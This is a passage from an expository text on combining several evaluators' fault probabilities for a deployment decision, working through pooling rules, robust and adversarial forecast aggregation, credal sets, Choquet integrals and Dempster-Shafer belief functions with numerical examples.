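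Suppose an organization uses the evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. If it restricts every system regardless of the report, it gets 4 when the system is sound and −16 when it is faulty. Deploying cleared systems and holding back flagged ones has expected payoffs of 9 and −18, respectively. Restricting cleared systems and holding back flagged ones has expected payoffs of 3.6 and −3.2. Choosing between these last two plans with a fair coin toss yields 6.3 and −10.6. Both are higher than the payoffs from always restricting, so no prior makes always restricting the best plan.

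This counts against ignoring a good evaluator, but much less against caution in general. Holding back, which gamma-maximin recommends for A and B, is also the best option at p = 0.30, so Wald's theorem does not rule it out as a single choice. The example also assumes that the error rates are known. If they are unknown, each possible pair of error rates defines further states, and always restricting becomes admissible again, because it is the best plan for an organization convinced that the evaluator is useless and that one system in ten is faulty.

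### Pooling formulas and the order of updating

Organizations that cannot specify a likelihood ratio often use a pooling formula. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the reported probabilities. Log-odds pooling averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. With equal weights, linear pooling of A and B gives 0.16 and log-odds pooling gives 0.086, and both results lead to restricting.

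The formulas correspond to different beliefs about the evaluators. Linear pooling is correct if one evaluator has all of the other's evidence and more, and if each evaluator's weight is the probability, given the reports, that it is the better informed. Equal log-odds pooling gives the same answer as the independence formula would if the shared prior were 0.086.

The two formulas also differ when further evidence arrives. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if pooling the reports and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating each report and then pooling. Suppose an inspection finds nothing wrong, which is 2.5 times as likely for a sound system as for a faulty one. If the organization averages A's and B's numbers before updating, the probability of a fault is 0.071 and it deploys. If it updates each number before averaging, the probability is 0.077 and it restricts.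 Linear pooling therefore makes the decision depend on the order of the two steps, even though the order carries no information about the system. Log-odds pooling gives 0.036 either way, because the new evidence shifts each evaluator's log-odds by the same amount and the weights add up to 1.

Log-odds pooling has a different defect. When there are more than two states, it can change a probability on which both evaluators agree, because it takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each state and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose both evaluators put the chance of no fault at 0.90, but one gives 0.09 to a coding fault and 0.01 to a design fault, while the other gives 0.01 and 0.09. With equal weights, the geometric means are 0.90, 0.03 and 0.03, which add up to 0.96, so after rescaling the probability of some fault is 0.0625. The organization would restrict if it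 used the 0.10 that both evaluators gave, but it deploys if it uses the pooled probability.

Linear pooling would have kept the agreed 0.10. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) recounts Aczél and Wagner's 1980 proof that linear pooling is the only method that preserves unanimity and makes the pooled probability of each event depend only on the probabilities the experts give that event. The wider conflict between unanimity and Bayes' rule is usually credited to a survey of the field, *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986). *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities* (Nau, 1999) summarizes their result as an impossibility theorem, under which pooled probabilities cannot both respect unanimity and follow Bayes' rule. With only two states, "fault" and "no fault", log-odds pooling does both, so the conflict concerns agreement on single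 events when there are more than two states.

How much the theorem should trouble a Bayesian is debatable. If the prior is 0.10 and two evaluators with independent evidence both report 0.02, the combined probability is 0.004, far below what either reported. Settling on 0.02 because they agree would discard half of the evidence. The theorem is therefore a much bigger problem for anyone who wants one formula for every panel than for an organization that models where the reports came from. Nau observes that standard Bayesian theory, which treats all probabilities as personal, gives little support to aggregation. To avoid the problem, he has experts state lower and upper probabilities instead of single ones, along with the stake they would risk on each.

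### A game against nature

All of these methods require the organization to supply a prior or a set of weights. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) study what an aggregator, meaning anyone who merges reports into one forecast, can guarantee without them. They treat the problem as a game against nature. The experts share a prior, and each sees a private signal and honestly reports the probability that Bayes' rule gives. The aggregator picks a rule for merging the reports, and nature picks the prior and how the signals depend on the truth. The aggregator's loss is the squared error of its forecast.

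An aggregator that minimized its worst-case expected squared error would have no reason to use the experts' reports. If an event has a probability of one half and the experts know nothing about it, every forecast has an expected loss of at least 1/4, and always forecasting 0.5 guarantees a loss of 1/4 in every case. Arieli and colleagues therefore minimize regret, which is the aggregator's expected loss minus that of an omniscient forecaster who knows the prior, the signals and how they arise. If the experts are useless, they don't help the omniscient forecaster either. With squared error, regret equals the average squared difference between the two forecasts. Regret can also rank options over a credal set, but here it ranks rules for merging reports.

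Unless the aggregator knows something about how the signals are related, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than ignoring the experts. Suppose two experts each see one of two independent fair coin flips, and the event occurs exactly when the flips differ. Both experts always report 0.5, although anyone who saw both flips would know whether the event occurs. The aggregator's regret is therefore at least 1/4, and it can guarantee no more than 1/4 by ignoring the experts.

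The guarantee improves greatly if one expert knows everything the other knows, even if the aggregator cannot tell which expert that is. In the worst case, the prior is one half and the less informed expert reports 0.19 or 0.81. After a report of 0.19, the better-informed expert usually learns that the event will not occur, but otherwise reports 0.81. The reverse happens after a report of 0.81. About 24% of the time, the aggregator therefore receives one report of 0.19 and one of 0.81 and cannot tell which is better informed. Its best forecast is 0.5, which is 0.31 away from the better-informed expert's report. The resulting regret is 0.236 × 0.309², or about 0.0225, and Arieli and colleagues found a rule that never does worse. The rule weights each report x by 1/(x(1 − x)), so that reports near 0 or 1 count for more, and uses the square roots of these weights when the reports differ by more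 than 0.4. The worst-case regret is 0.0625 for simple averaging and at least 0.071 for always following the more extreme report.

If instead the experts' signals are independent given the truth, the only unknown is the prior. Arieli and colleagues suggest using the average of the two reports as the prior. For A and B, the prior is then 0.16 and the combined probability is 0.044, so the organization deploys. The weighting rule for ordered experts also gives 0.044, because the two formulas are algebraically identical when the reports differ by at most 0.4. The average-prior rule has a regret of 0.0260, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0225. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) achieved 0.0226 with a rule that had to be constructed numerically.

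### The log-odds rule

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives a one-line formula with almost the same guarantee. The formula adds the two experts' log-odds and multiplies the sum by a constant α. With α = 0.5, this is equal log-odds pooling. With α = 1, it multiplies the odds, which counts the prior twice because each report already contains it. For example, if the prior is 0.8 and both experts report 8/9, multiplying the odds gives 0.985, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.941. The best α found by numerical search was 0.5168.

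| Rule | Worst-case regret, independent evidence | Result for 0.02 and 0.30 | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.0625 | 0.160 | Restrict |
| Average as prior | 0.0260 | 0.044 | Deploy |
| Adjusted average as prior | 0.0250 | 0.045 | Deploy |
| Log-odds rule, α = 0.5168 | 0.0226 | 0.080 | Restrict |

The last three rules have nearly the same guarantee but lead to different actions. A regret of 0.0225 corresponds to a typical distance of 0.15 from the omniscient forecast, while the organization's two break-even points, 0.075 and 0.20, are only 0.125 apart. Even the best possible guarantee is therefore too weak to determine which action to take. Squared error is also the wrong measure for this decision, because an error matters to the organization only if it moves the forecast across a break-even point.

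Chen, Peng and Tang focus on a harder game, in which the hidden state makes the event more or less likely but does not settle whether it occurs. For example, an evaluator might learn that developers built the system in a hurry, which raises the chance of a fault without showing that there is one. The aggregator does not know how likely the event is in either state. No rule can then guarantee a regret below 0.0234, and the log-odds rule achieves 0.0255 with α = 0.585, compared with 0.0311 for the average-prior rule. With this α, A's and B's reports combine to 0.059 and the organization deploys, so its action changes depending on whether the evidence is about the fault itself or only about something that makes a fault more likely.

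### The value of knowing the prior

Arieli and colleagues show that adding more experts does not help in this game. With many experts whose signals are equally informative and independent given the truth, the best regret that any rule can guarantee approaches 1/4, so in the worst case the aggregator might as well always forecast 0.5.

Their explanation uses two worlds in which every expert reports either 0.25 or 0.75. The event has a prior probability of 0.5 in one world and 0.7 in the other. Suppose three quarters of a large crowd report 0.75. In the first world, this means the event has occurred. In the second, it means the event has not occurred, since otherwise about 96% of the crowd would have reported 0.75. However large the crowd, one must therefore know the prior to tell whether the event occurred. Adding more worlds can make nearly every pattern of reports consistent with either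 outcome.

This is a worst case, and regret grows partly because the omniscient forecaster also benefits from a larger crowd. Still, an organization with several decent evaluators may gain more from learning their prior than from hiring another evaluator. It can ask each evaluator what it would have reported before examining the system, or it can look at past reports. Chen, Peng and Tang point out that the reports of an expert who follows Bayes' rule average out to the prior, so a long list of them reveals the prior even if nobody recorded the outcomes. In the standard game with independent evidence, knowing the prior reduces regret to zero. If A's and B's past reports have clearly different averages, either they did not share a prior or at least one of them is miscalibrated, and the simple formula does not apply.

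Neyman and Roughgarden measure how much knowing the prior helps, without assuming that the experts' signals are independent. They assume only that, roughly, each further signal adds less than the one before. Averaging two experts' forecasts achieves at least 70.6% of the improvement over the prior that someone who knew every signal would achieve. An aggregator that knows the prior can raise this guarantee to 76.0% by extremizing, which means moving the average further from the prior. With seven experts, the guarantees are 24.8% for averaging and 31.4% for extremizing. The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps, ranging from none when they all have the same evidence to a lot when their evidence is independent.

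Extremizing and the independence formula can disagree even about whether the combined probability should be above or below the prior. If the prior is 0.10, A's and B's average of 0.16 is above it, so extremizing raises the average towards 0.20, where the organization would hold back. The independence formula gives 0.073, which is below the prior, because A's evidence changes the odds by a larger factor than B's, even though B's report is further from 0.10 in absolute terms.

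An aggregator can also use evaluators' predictions of each other's recommendations. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) studies two experts who each recommend one of two actions and predict the other's recommendation. When the experts disagree, the aggregator follows the one who predicted the other more accurately. If their signals are independent given the truth, this cuts worst-case regret, here the shortfall in the chance of choosing correctly, from 0.5 to 1/3. The predictions don't help if the signals can be correlated arbitrarily. They also don't improve the guarantee for experts of differing quality if the aggregator can randomize, since choosing at random between conflicting recommendations already reduces regret to 0.25.

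### Evaluators who try to mislead

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) drops the assumption that every expert is honest. Each expert reports only "high" or "low". The honest experts are equally accurate, and their errors may be correlated in any way. Up to k others are adversaries who know the truth, see the honest reports and coordinate their lies. If the aggregator's loss is the absolute error, the best rule is the truncated mean. It discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest, much as sports federations have long done with judges' scores.

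The truncated mean is optimal only if adversaries are rare enough. For evaluators with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, Guo and Kong's condition allows about 41% to be adversaries when faults and sound systems are equally common, but only about 17% when the fault rate is 0.143. If there are too many adversaries, the best rule ignores the reports.

Absolute error suits an aggregator whose goal is to name the more likely state. An organization with very unequal stakes needs a probability, for which squared error is a better measure. Under squared error, the optimal rule depends on the prior and on the honest evaluators' accuracy. Guo and Kong prove that the best forecast is 0.5 if neither is known, and that it is the prior if only the prior is known. Both results hold even when nobody lies, so an organization that uses robust aggregation still has to estimate reliability.

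Suppose ten evaluators have the accuracy just described, the fault rate is 0.143, and one evaluator may be an adversary. The forecast is 0.041 if at most one evaluator flags the system, rises in equal steps with each further flag, and reaches its maximum of 0.534 at nine. The organization deploys the system with at most one flag, restricts it with two or three, and holds it back with four or more. Even with ten flags, the forecast is slightly below the 0.57 that a single flag from an honest evaluator would justify, because the rule guards against honest evaluators all erring together.

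Guo and Kong tested their rules on a group of 100 image classifiers, each trained on 20,000 pictures, and then added adversaries to the group. When the adversaries always contradicted the honest majority, the squared-error rule did best, majority vote came close, and simple averaging got worse quickly as adversaries were added. With a few adversaries that answered at random, averaging sometimes did better than the optimal rule, which was needlessly conservative. With only A and B, the truncated mean helps no more than the median.

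### What calibration alone guarantees

*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) drops the assumptions about priors and signals and requires only that each expert is calibrated. In its example, one weather forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/3 for the first two thirds of a period and 2/3 for the last third. Another gives 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 afterwards. If both are calibrated, it must rain on two thirds of the days in the first and last parts of the period, and never in the middle part. Averaging the forecasts gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which is wrong in all three parts.

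Calibration rarely determines the answer so completely. Guo, Li and Mu therefore use linear programming to find the rule with the highest guaranteed payoff across all the probabilities that calibration allows. If the experts are exactly calibrated, this guarantee is at least as high as the payoff from following the best single expert, but it can be lower than the payoff of a Bayesian who knew how the experts' evidence arose. The method uses the decision-maker's own payoffs, so it avoids the mismatch between squared error and the organization's break-even points.

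The same reasoning can settle the choice between A and B. Suppose A has rated 1,000 systems at 0.02, B has rated 150 at 0.30, and 120 systems received both ratings. If A is calibrated, 20 of its 1,000 systems are faulty, so at most 20 of the 120 are. If B is calibrated, 45 of its 150 systems are faulty. Only 30 of those 150 were not also rated by A, so at least 15 of the 120 are faulty. If both are calibrated, the fault rate among the 120 is between 0.125 and 0.167. Restricting is best throughout that range, so the organization can act without choosing a single probability.

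## Building a set of probabilities or a capacity from the reports

The range from 0.125 to 0.167 came from a record of systems that both evaluators had rated. An organization without such a record has to build its set of probabilities from the reports themselves. There are several ways to do this, and when A reports 0.02 and B reports 0.30, the same cautious rule can lead to any of the three actions, depending on the method used.

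### What all evaluators allow, and what any of them allows

Evaluators sometimes report ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose A allows any fault probability from 0.01 to 0.12, and B allows any from 0.08 to 0.40. An organization that trusts both can keep only the values that both allow, from 0.08 to 0.12. Restricting is best throughout that range. Troffaes (2006), in *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions*, calls this the conjunction rule. It gets as much information as possible from every evaluator, and adding an evaluator can narrow the set but never widen it.

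The rule fails when evaluators contradict each other, because no value then satisfies them all. Troffaes explains this failure through bets, where trusting an evaluator means accepting its prices. With the original reports, A's price is 98 for a ticket that pays 100 if there is no fault, and B's price is 30 for a ticket that pays 100 if there is a fault. An organization that accepted both prices would pay 128 for two tickets that together pay 100 whether or not there is a fault.

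The organization can instead keep every value that at least one evaluator allows. This union always exists. Its lower envelope gives each event its smallest probability across the set. This is a prudent summary when nobody knows which member of the set is right, and *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) notes that the members may come from different experts.

But the union never shrinks as evaluators join. If eight more evaluators all reported 0.05, the union would still run from 0.02 to 0.30, and one careless report of 0.90 would raise its upper end to 0.90. Nau objects that the union reflects only the least informative opinions and the intersection only the most extreme ones, whereas the combined result from a large panel ought to settle near some average opinion. Neither construction lets the organization give a better evaluator more influence.

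Troffaes warns that using the intersection when there is one and the union otherwise gives unstable results. If B's range starts at 0.119 instead of 0.08, the intersection with A's range is 0.119 to 0.12, and the lower expectation of restricting is 1.6. If B's range starts at 0.121, the intersection is empty, the union reaches 0.40, and the lower expectation of restricting drops to −4. A change of 0.002 in one report therefore switches the cautious choice from restricting to holding back.

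### Sets of weights

An organization that is reluctant to choose a single weighting for a linear pool can use a set of weightings instead. If it allows every weighting of A and B, the pooled probabilities cover the whole interval from 0.02 to 0.30, and it holds back under gamma-maximin. To get a less extreme answer, the organization has to exclude some weightings.

Athanassoglou, Bosetti and de Maere d'Aertrycke (2012), in *Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, start from equal weights and allow all weights that are close enough to them. For N evaluators with weights w₁ to w_N, the distance from equal weights is

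d = √Σ(wᵢ − 1/N)².

Limiting d also caps each evaluator's weight at 1/N + d√((N − 1)/N). With a squared distance of d² = 0.1, the largest possible weight is 0.48 in a panel of five and 0.40 in a panel of ten.

The worst case over these weights has a simple form as long as no evaluator's weight falls to zero. If uᵢ is an option's expected utility according to evaluator i, and ū is the plain average of these values, then the lower expectation is

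ū − d√Σ(uᵢ − ū)².

An option therefore loses value in proportion to how much the evaluators disagree about it. Restricting is worth 3.6 according to A and −2 according to B, so its lower expectation is 0.8 − 3.96d, which is positive until the distance d reaches about 0.20. At that distance, either evaluator can have at most 64% of the weight. Below it, the cautious rule selects restricting, as maximizing expected utility with equal weights would, and above it, the cautious rule selects holding back.

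*Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree* (Athanassoglou and Bosetti, 2015) applied the model to a survey of solar-energy experts. Fourteen experts estimated the cost of solar electricity in 2030 if the European Union kept its research spending constant, raised it by 50% or doubled it. The benefit to Europe was about $190 billion if solar electricity cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour and zero if it cost more than 8 cents, so the value of the research depended heavily on the weight given to the optimistic experts. Doubling looked worthwhile even after allowing for the disagreement, and a 50% increase was likely to rank below one of the other two options whatever the weights. The second finding is more useful because it removes an option without anyone having to settle the weights.

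Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues from axioms that the order of pooling and updating ought to matter when the experts started from different priors. If so, linear pooling's dependence on that order may not be the defect it looked like. In Yang's example, Alice gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to no outbreak, a mild outbreak and a severe one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When an outbreak occurs, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these updated opinions might well trust both equally, but someone who heard the original ones has a reason to trust Alice less, because she thought an outbreak unlikely.

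Yang therefore limits the requirement that the order not matter to cases where the experts agreed beforehand on the probability of every state that the evidence rules out. Yang then adds two conditions that make the decision-maker respect unanimous experts, and proves that a decision-maker who accepts Savage's sure-thing principle must use linear pooling with fixed weights. One who is averse to ambiguity must use a set of weights and value each option at its worst case over that set.

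The unanimity conditions are open to doubt, however, for the same reason as in single-number pooling. If two evaluators with independent evidence and a shared prior of 0.10 both report 0.15, every weighted average is 0.15 and the organization restricts. But Bayes' rule gives 0.22, and at that probability the organization should hold back. Sets of weights represent disagreement between evaluators but not how their independent evidence adds up. The resulting set of probabilities also shrinks to a point when the evaluators agree, even if all of them are wrong.

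### Trusting one evaluator most of the time

An organization may have a favourite evaluator without trusting it completely. Robust statistics offers a model for this case, known as contamination. The organization accepts A's distribution P except for a share e of cases, about which it assumes nothing. Its credal set contains every distribution of the form

(1 − e)P + eR,

where R can be any distribution at all. Benavoli and Antonucci (2009), in *Aggregating Imprecise Probabilistic Knowledge*, call this a linear-vacuous mixture, since it mixes an ordinary probability with complete ignorance.

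Leaving aside events that are certain or impossible, the lower probability of an event is (1 − e) times A's probability, and the upper probability is that number plus e. With e = 0.1, the probability of a fault lies between 0.018 and 0.118. The extreme members of the set, as *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes them, put the whole of e on a single state. An option does worst when that state is its worst one, so its lower expectation is

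(1 − e) × (expected utility under P) + e × (worst payoff).

The lower expectation is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 90 = −1.8 for deploying, 0.9 × 3.6 − 0.1 × 16 = 1.64 for restricting, and 0 for holding back. Restricting is the cautious choice, although it is not the best choice under any single evaluator's number. The result depends on e, the degree of doubt about A. Deploying has the highest lower expectation when e is below about 0.056, restricting when e is between about 0.056 and 0.184, and holding back when e is higher.

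The earlier Bayesian treatment of the same doubt raised A's 0.02 only to 0.028 because it assumed that a broken evaluator's reports are unrelated to the truth, and the organization would still deploy at 0.028. Contamination allows for A's failures coinciding with faults, which is a real danger if, for example, the design flaw that causes the fault also confuses the evaluator.

The drawback of this protection is that the worst payoff gets a weight of e, however improbable it is. Adding a far-fetched state in which restricting loses 1,000 lowers the lower expectation of restricting from 1.64 to −96.76, even if A gives that state no probability. A related model keeps every distribution that differs from A's by at most e on every event. It gives a range of 0 to 0.12 for the probability of a fault and has the same weakness. Both models work better when the worst outcome is well defined than when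 people can always imagine something worse.

### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A set of distributions can be awkward to store and compute with, so many authors replace it with a single function on events, called a capacity. A capacity gives 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and never gives an event less than any part of that event. Unlike probabilities, the capacities of two disjoint events need not sum to the capacity of their union. Lower envelopes are capacities, as are belief functions, which measure how much evidence supports each event.

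To average payoffs with a capacity, the agent uses the Choquet integral. The agent orders the states from best to worst and weights each one by how much v increases when that state is added to the better ones. With an ordinary probability, these weights are the probabilities of the states, and the result is expected utility. For A and B, the lower envelope gives 0.70 to "no fault" and the bad state gets the remaining 0.30, so the value of deploying is 10 × 0.70 − 90 × 0.30 = −20.

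This is also the lower expectation of deploying over the interval from 0.02 to 0.30, and with only two states the two always agree. With more states, the comparison requires two definitions. The core of v is the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least as much as v does. A capacity is 2-monotone if, for all events E and F,

v(E or F) + v(E and F) ≥ v(E) + v(F).

Pelessoni and Vicig (2017) recall in *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* that when a capacity is a lower envelope, its Choquet integral never exceeds the lowest expected value over its core. The two are equal for every option exactly when the capacity is 2-monotone.

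Without 2-monotonicity, the Choquet integral can be too low even when all the evaluators agree on the expected payoff. Suppose a faulty system has its fault in one of four modules. One evaluator gives modules 1 and 2 a chance of one half each, and another gives modules 3 and 4 one half each. A search plan pays 2 if the fault is in module 1, 1 if it is in module 3 or 4, and 0 if it is in module 2. Its expected payoff is exactly 1 under both evaluators' distributions and under every other distribution in the set. The lower envelope gives 0 to module 1 and 0.5 to "module 1, 3 or 4", so the Choquet integral is 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, half the expected payoff.

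The lower envelope of an ε-contaminated set of probabilities is 2-monotone, and *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (Caprio, 2024) restates the older result that the set is exactly the core of that envelope. An organization that uses contamination can therefore store only the lower probabilities and use the Choquet integral to get the correct lower expectation of every option.

### What lower probabilities lose

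Caprio points out that a set built from several reports is usually smaller than the core of its lower envelope. In that case, an organization that stores only the lower probabilities loses some of what the evaluators reported, even if the capacity is 2-monotone.

Suppose the organization is considering a trial of the system, and there are three possible states: no fault, a fault the trial catches, and a fault it misses. The trial's payoffs in these states are 0, 10 and −100 respectively. Evaluator C gives the states probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and evaluator D gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The trial's expected payoff is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 under C's probabilities and 3 − 10 = −7 under D's. Its lower expectation over the two reports and all their mixtures is −7.

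The Choquet integral needs the lower probabilities of a growing group of states, starting with the best.

| Event | C | D | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught fault | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Caught fault or no fault | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Any of the three states | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The caught fault gets a weight of 0.05, no fault gets 0.85 and the missed fault gets 0.10. The integral is 10 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.85 − 100 × 0.10 = −9.5.

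Lower envelopes on three states are always 2-monotone, so −9.5 is the true minimum over the core. The gap of 2.5 arises because the core contains distributions that are not mixtures of the evaluators' reports. One is (0.85, 0.05, 0.10), which combines C's low probability of a caught fault with D's high probability of a missed one. A mixture that gives a missed fault 0.10 must put all its weight on D, and therefore also gives a caught fault 0.30. D's high probability of a missed fault comes with a high probability of a caught one, but the lower envelope loses this link because it records the minimum for each event separately.

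The gap can change a decision. If cancelling the trial has a payoff of −8, an agent that compares lower expectations over the reports runs the trial, since −7 is better than −8, while an agent that uses the Choquet integral cancels it.

Splitting the trial into two parts shows the same thing. One part pays 10 for a caught fault, and the other costs 100 for a missed one. Their lower expectations are 0.5, from C, and −10, from D, which sum to −9.5. The two parts are comonotonic, meaning that moving from one state to another never makes one part better and the other worse. According to *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008), a Choquet integral can reproduce lower expectations that meet a basic consistency condition exactly when they are additive for all comonotonic options. Here they are not additive. The trial's lower expectation differs from −9.5 because a single distribution has to account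 for both parts at once.

The remedy is to store more than lower probabilities. Walley proved that the lower expectations of all options together fully determine a closed convex set of distributions. In practice, it's simplest to keep the reports and compute each option's expected payoff under each one.

### Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility

A capacity can also be derived from an agent's preferences, much as Savage derived a probability. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, did this by weakening the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. The usual axiom requires an agent who prefers f to g to also prefer a coin toss between f and h to a coin toss between g and h, for any h.

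Ellsberg's unknown urn shows what is wrong with this requirement for an agent that dislikes ambiguity. As before, an agent whose credal set for red runs from 0.4 to 0.6 values a $100 bet on either colour at $40, so it prefers a sure $45 to the bet on red. Suppose a fair coin now decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or a bet on black. The mixture of red and black gives a 50% chance of $100 whichever colour comes up, so it is worth $50, while the mixture of $45 and black is worth only $42.50. The agent now prefers the mixture with red, because the bet on black pays exactly when the bet on red does not, so mixing the two removes the ambiguity.

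Schmeidler therefore requires independence only when f, g and h are comonotonic, so that none of them can hedge another. The bets on red and black are not comonotonic, so the weaker axiom permits the reversal. Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy this axiom and are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic, and the agent is not indifferent between all options. It then acts as if it had a utility function and a unique capacity and chose the option with the highest Choquet integral of utility. Schmeidler's proof relies on lotteries with known chances, such as the coin. Gilboa derived a similar result without such lotteries, using Savage's framework.

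If the capacity is 2-monotone, the agent behaves exactly like one that applies gamma-maximin to the core. The theorem also allows capacities that are not 2-monotone. For example, a capacity that gives 0.6 each to red and black describes a bettor who prefers the unknown urn. Choquet expected utility can therefore represent more attitudes to ambiguity than gamma-maximin. But it can represent fewer sets of beliefs, since no capacity on the three states of the trial gives every option its lowest expected value under C and D.

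Schmeidler's theorem, like Savage's, does not determine which numbers to use. Yang describes an approach by Amarante and Ghossoub that lets an organization derive them from its evaluators by putting the capacity on the evaluators instead of the states. The organization first computes each option's expected payoff according to every evaluator, then averages these values with a Choquet integral. If A alone and B alone each get a capacity of 0.4, restricting is worth 3.6 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the organization restricts. This order of steps also avoids the loss in the trial example, because it keeps each evaluator's report intact. If C alone and D alone each get 0, the integral is the lower of their expected payoffs, −7.

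### Who fixes the width

Someone still has to choose e, the limit on the weights, or the capacity. In the running example that choice largely determines the action.

| Credal set | Fault probability | Lower expectation, deploy | Lower expectation, restrict | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with e = 0.05 | 0.019–0.069 | 3.1 | 2.62 | Deploy |
| A with e = 0.10 | 0.018–0.118 | −1.8 | 1.64 | Restrict |
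| A and B, neither above 60% weight | 0.132–0.188 | −8.8 | 0.24 | Restrict |
| Average of A and B with e = 0.10 | 0.144–0.244 | −14.4 | −0.88 | Hold back |
| All averages of A and B | 0.02–0.30 | −20 | −2 | Hold back |

An expected-utility maximizer must also use judgement to choose its weights and prior, so the need for judgement is not by itself an objection to using sets of probabilities. But a set is only as objective as the judgement used to choose its boundary.

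Records can help the organization estimate e. If an audit of 60 of A's past reports finds 3 that are worthless, the best estimate of e is 0.05, and under the cautious rule the organization deploys. But 60 reports are a small sample. The 95% upper confidence limit for e is about 0.12, and at that value the organization restricts under the same rule. It therefore has to decide how cautious to be about e as well as about the fault.

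Nau's method also lets evaluators use their stakes to express their own uncertainty. Each expert gives several nested intervals and risks the largest share of a limited stake on the widest one. The organization averages the experts' statements in proportion to their total stakes. This makes the size of a conflict measurable, instead of leaving an empty set of probabilities. In one of Nau's examples, one expert puts the probability of an event below 0.4 and another puts it above 0.5, each with limited confidence, and an opponent could make a sure profit of only 5% of the combined stake. The method suits human experts better than laboratory tests or statistical models, which have nothing to stake.

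Athanassoglou and Bosetti doubt that any width is objectively correct and recommend trying a range. The useful result is the width at which the decision changes. The organization may find it easier to judge whether A could be worthless in more than 5.6% of cases than to name the exact percentage. Readers who reject ambiguity aversion can treat the exercise as a sensitivity analysis of an ordinary expected-utility calculation. If a small move away from equal weights changes the best action, it is worth estimating the weights more carefully.

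A set can also exclude every opinion that could be true. In an example from Athanassoglou and Bosetti, one expert says that some water is freezing and another says that it is boiling. If one of them must be right, weights near equality produce only distributions under which the water is tepid, so the set excludes both experts' opinions. The same happens with A and B when neither may exceed 60% of the weight. Restricting is worth at least 0.24 under every distribution in the resulting set, but it is worth −2 if B is right, so 0.24 is not a guaranteed minimum. An expected-utility maximizer can still use the probability 0.16 to summarize even odds between A and B.

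Outcomes can show that a set is too narrow. Suppose the organization kept the range from 0.018 to 0.118 for each of 200 independent systems, and 40 turned out to be faulty. Even at the top of the range, we would expect only about 24 faulty systems, and chance would very rarely produce 40. Caprio describes a test for problems with many states. The analyst uses half the data to find the member of the set that fits best, and the other half to check whether the data come from a distribution close to it.

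No test of this kind can reveal a set that is too wide, since the range from 0 to 1 fits every record. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) measures width by the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event, which equals e for a contaminated set and 0.28 for all averages of A and B. That number does not show whether the width is excessive. A better sign is that the organization holds systems back whether the reports are good or bad. The organization can also calculate how much it lost by holding back. If engineers later examine 500 systems that it held back under the range from 0.02 to 0.30 and find 30 faulty, the fault rate was about 0.06, and deploying them would have gained 4 per system on average. Allowing for sampling error, the rate was probably between 0.04 and 0.08, so the organization can lower the top of its range for similar systems.

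These checks apply to averages. If half of the systems have a fault probability of 0.02 and half have one of 0.20, the overall rate of 0.11 lies inside the range from 0.018 to 0.118, but the range is wrong for the second half, whose probability of 0.20 lies outside it. Splitting the record by type of system, or by what each evaluator reported, can expose the error if enough cases remain in each group.

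## Discounting doubtful sources with belief functions

An organization may know roughly how often an evaluator's reports are worthless without knowing what the truth tends to be in those cases. To handle such evidence, Arthur Dempster in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer in a 1976 book developed a theory in which part of a report's weight can support no particular answer.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) introduces the theory with a courtroom example. A witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. If she is reliable, he is guilty; otherwise, her accusation is no evidence either way. The jury therefore has a belief of 0.80 in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, because no evidence supports it. With ordinary probabilities, a 0.80 chance of guilt would imply a 0.20 chance of innocence. The plausibility of a claim is 1 minus the belief in its opposite, so it is 1 for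 Mustard's guilt and 0.20 for his innocence.

### Mass on sets of states

A mass function m distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of states, where a probability distribution would spread it over single states. The mass of a set is the share of the evidence that points to that set and to nothing more precise. The witness puts 0.80 on "guilty" and 0.20 on "guilty or innocent". For any event E,

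Bel(E) = the sum of m(S) over all sets S that lie inside E,

Pl(E) = the sum of m(S) over all sets S that overlap E.

In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2019) describes belief in E as the probability that the evidence implies E, and plausibility as the probability that the evidence does not contradict E.

Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, show why this freedom is useful. An expert gives component 1 a 0.3 chance of having caused a failure and knows nothing about the other two components. Splitting the remaining 0.7 evenly gives them 0.35 each, which is far more precise than the expert's knowledge supports. A mass function can instead assign 0.7 to "component 2 or 3" without dividing it between them. Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, can be represented the same way, with a mass of 1/3 on red and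 2/3 on "black or yellow".

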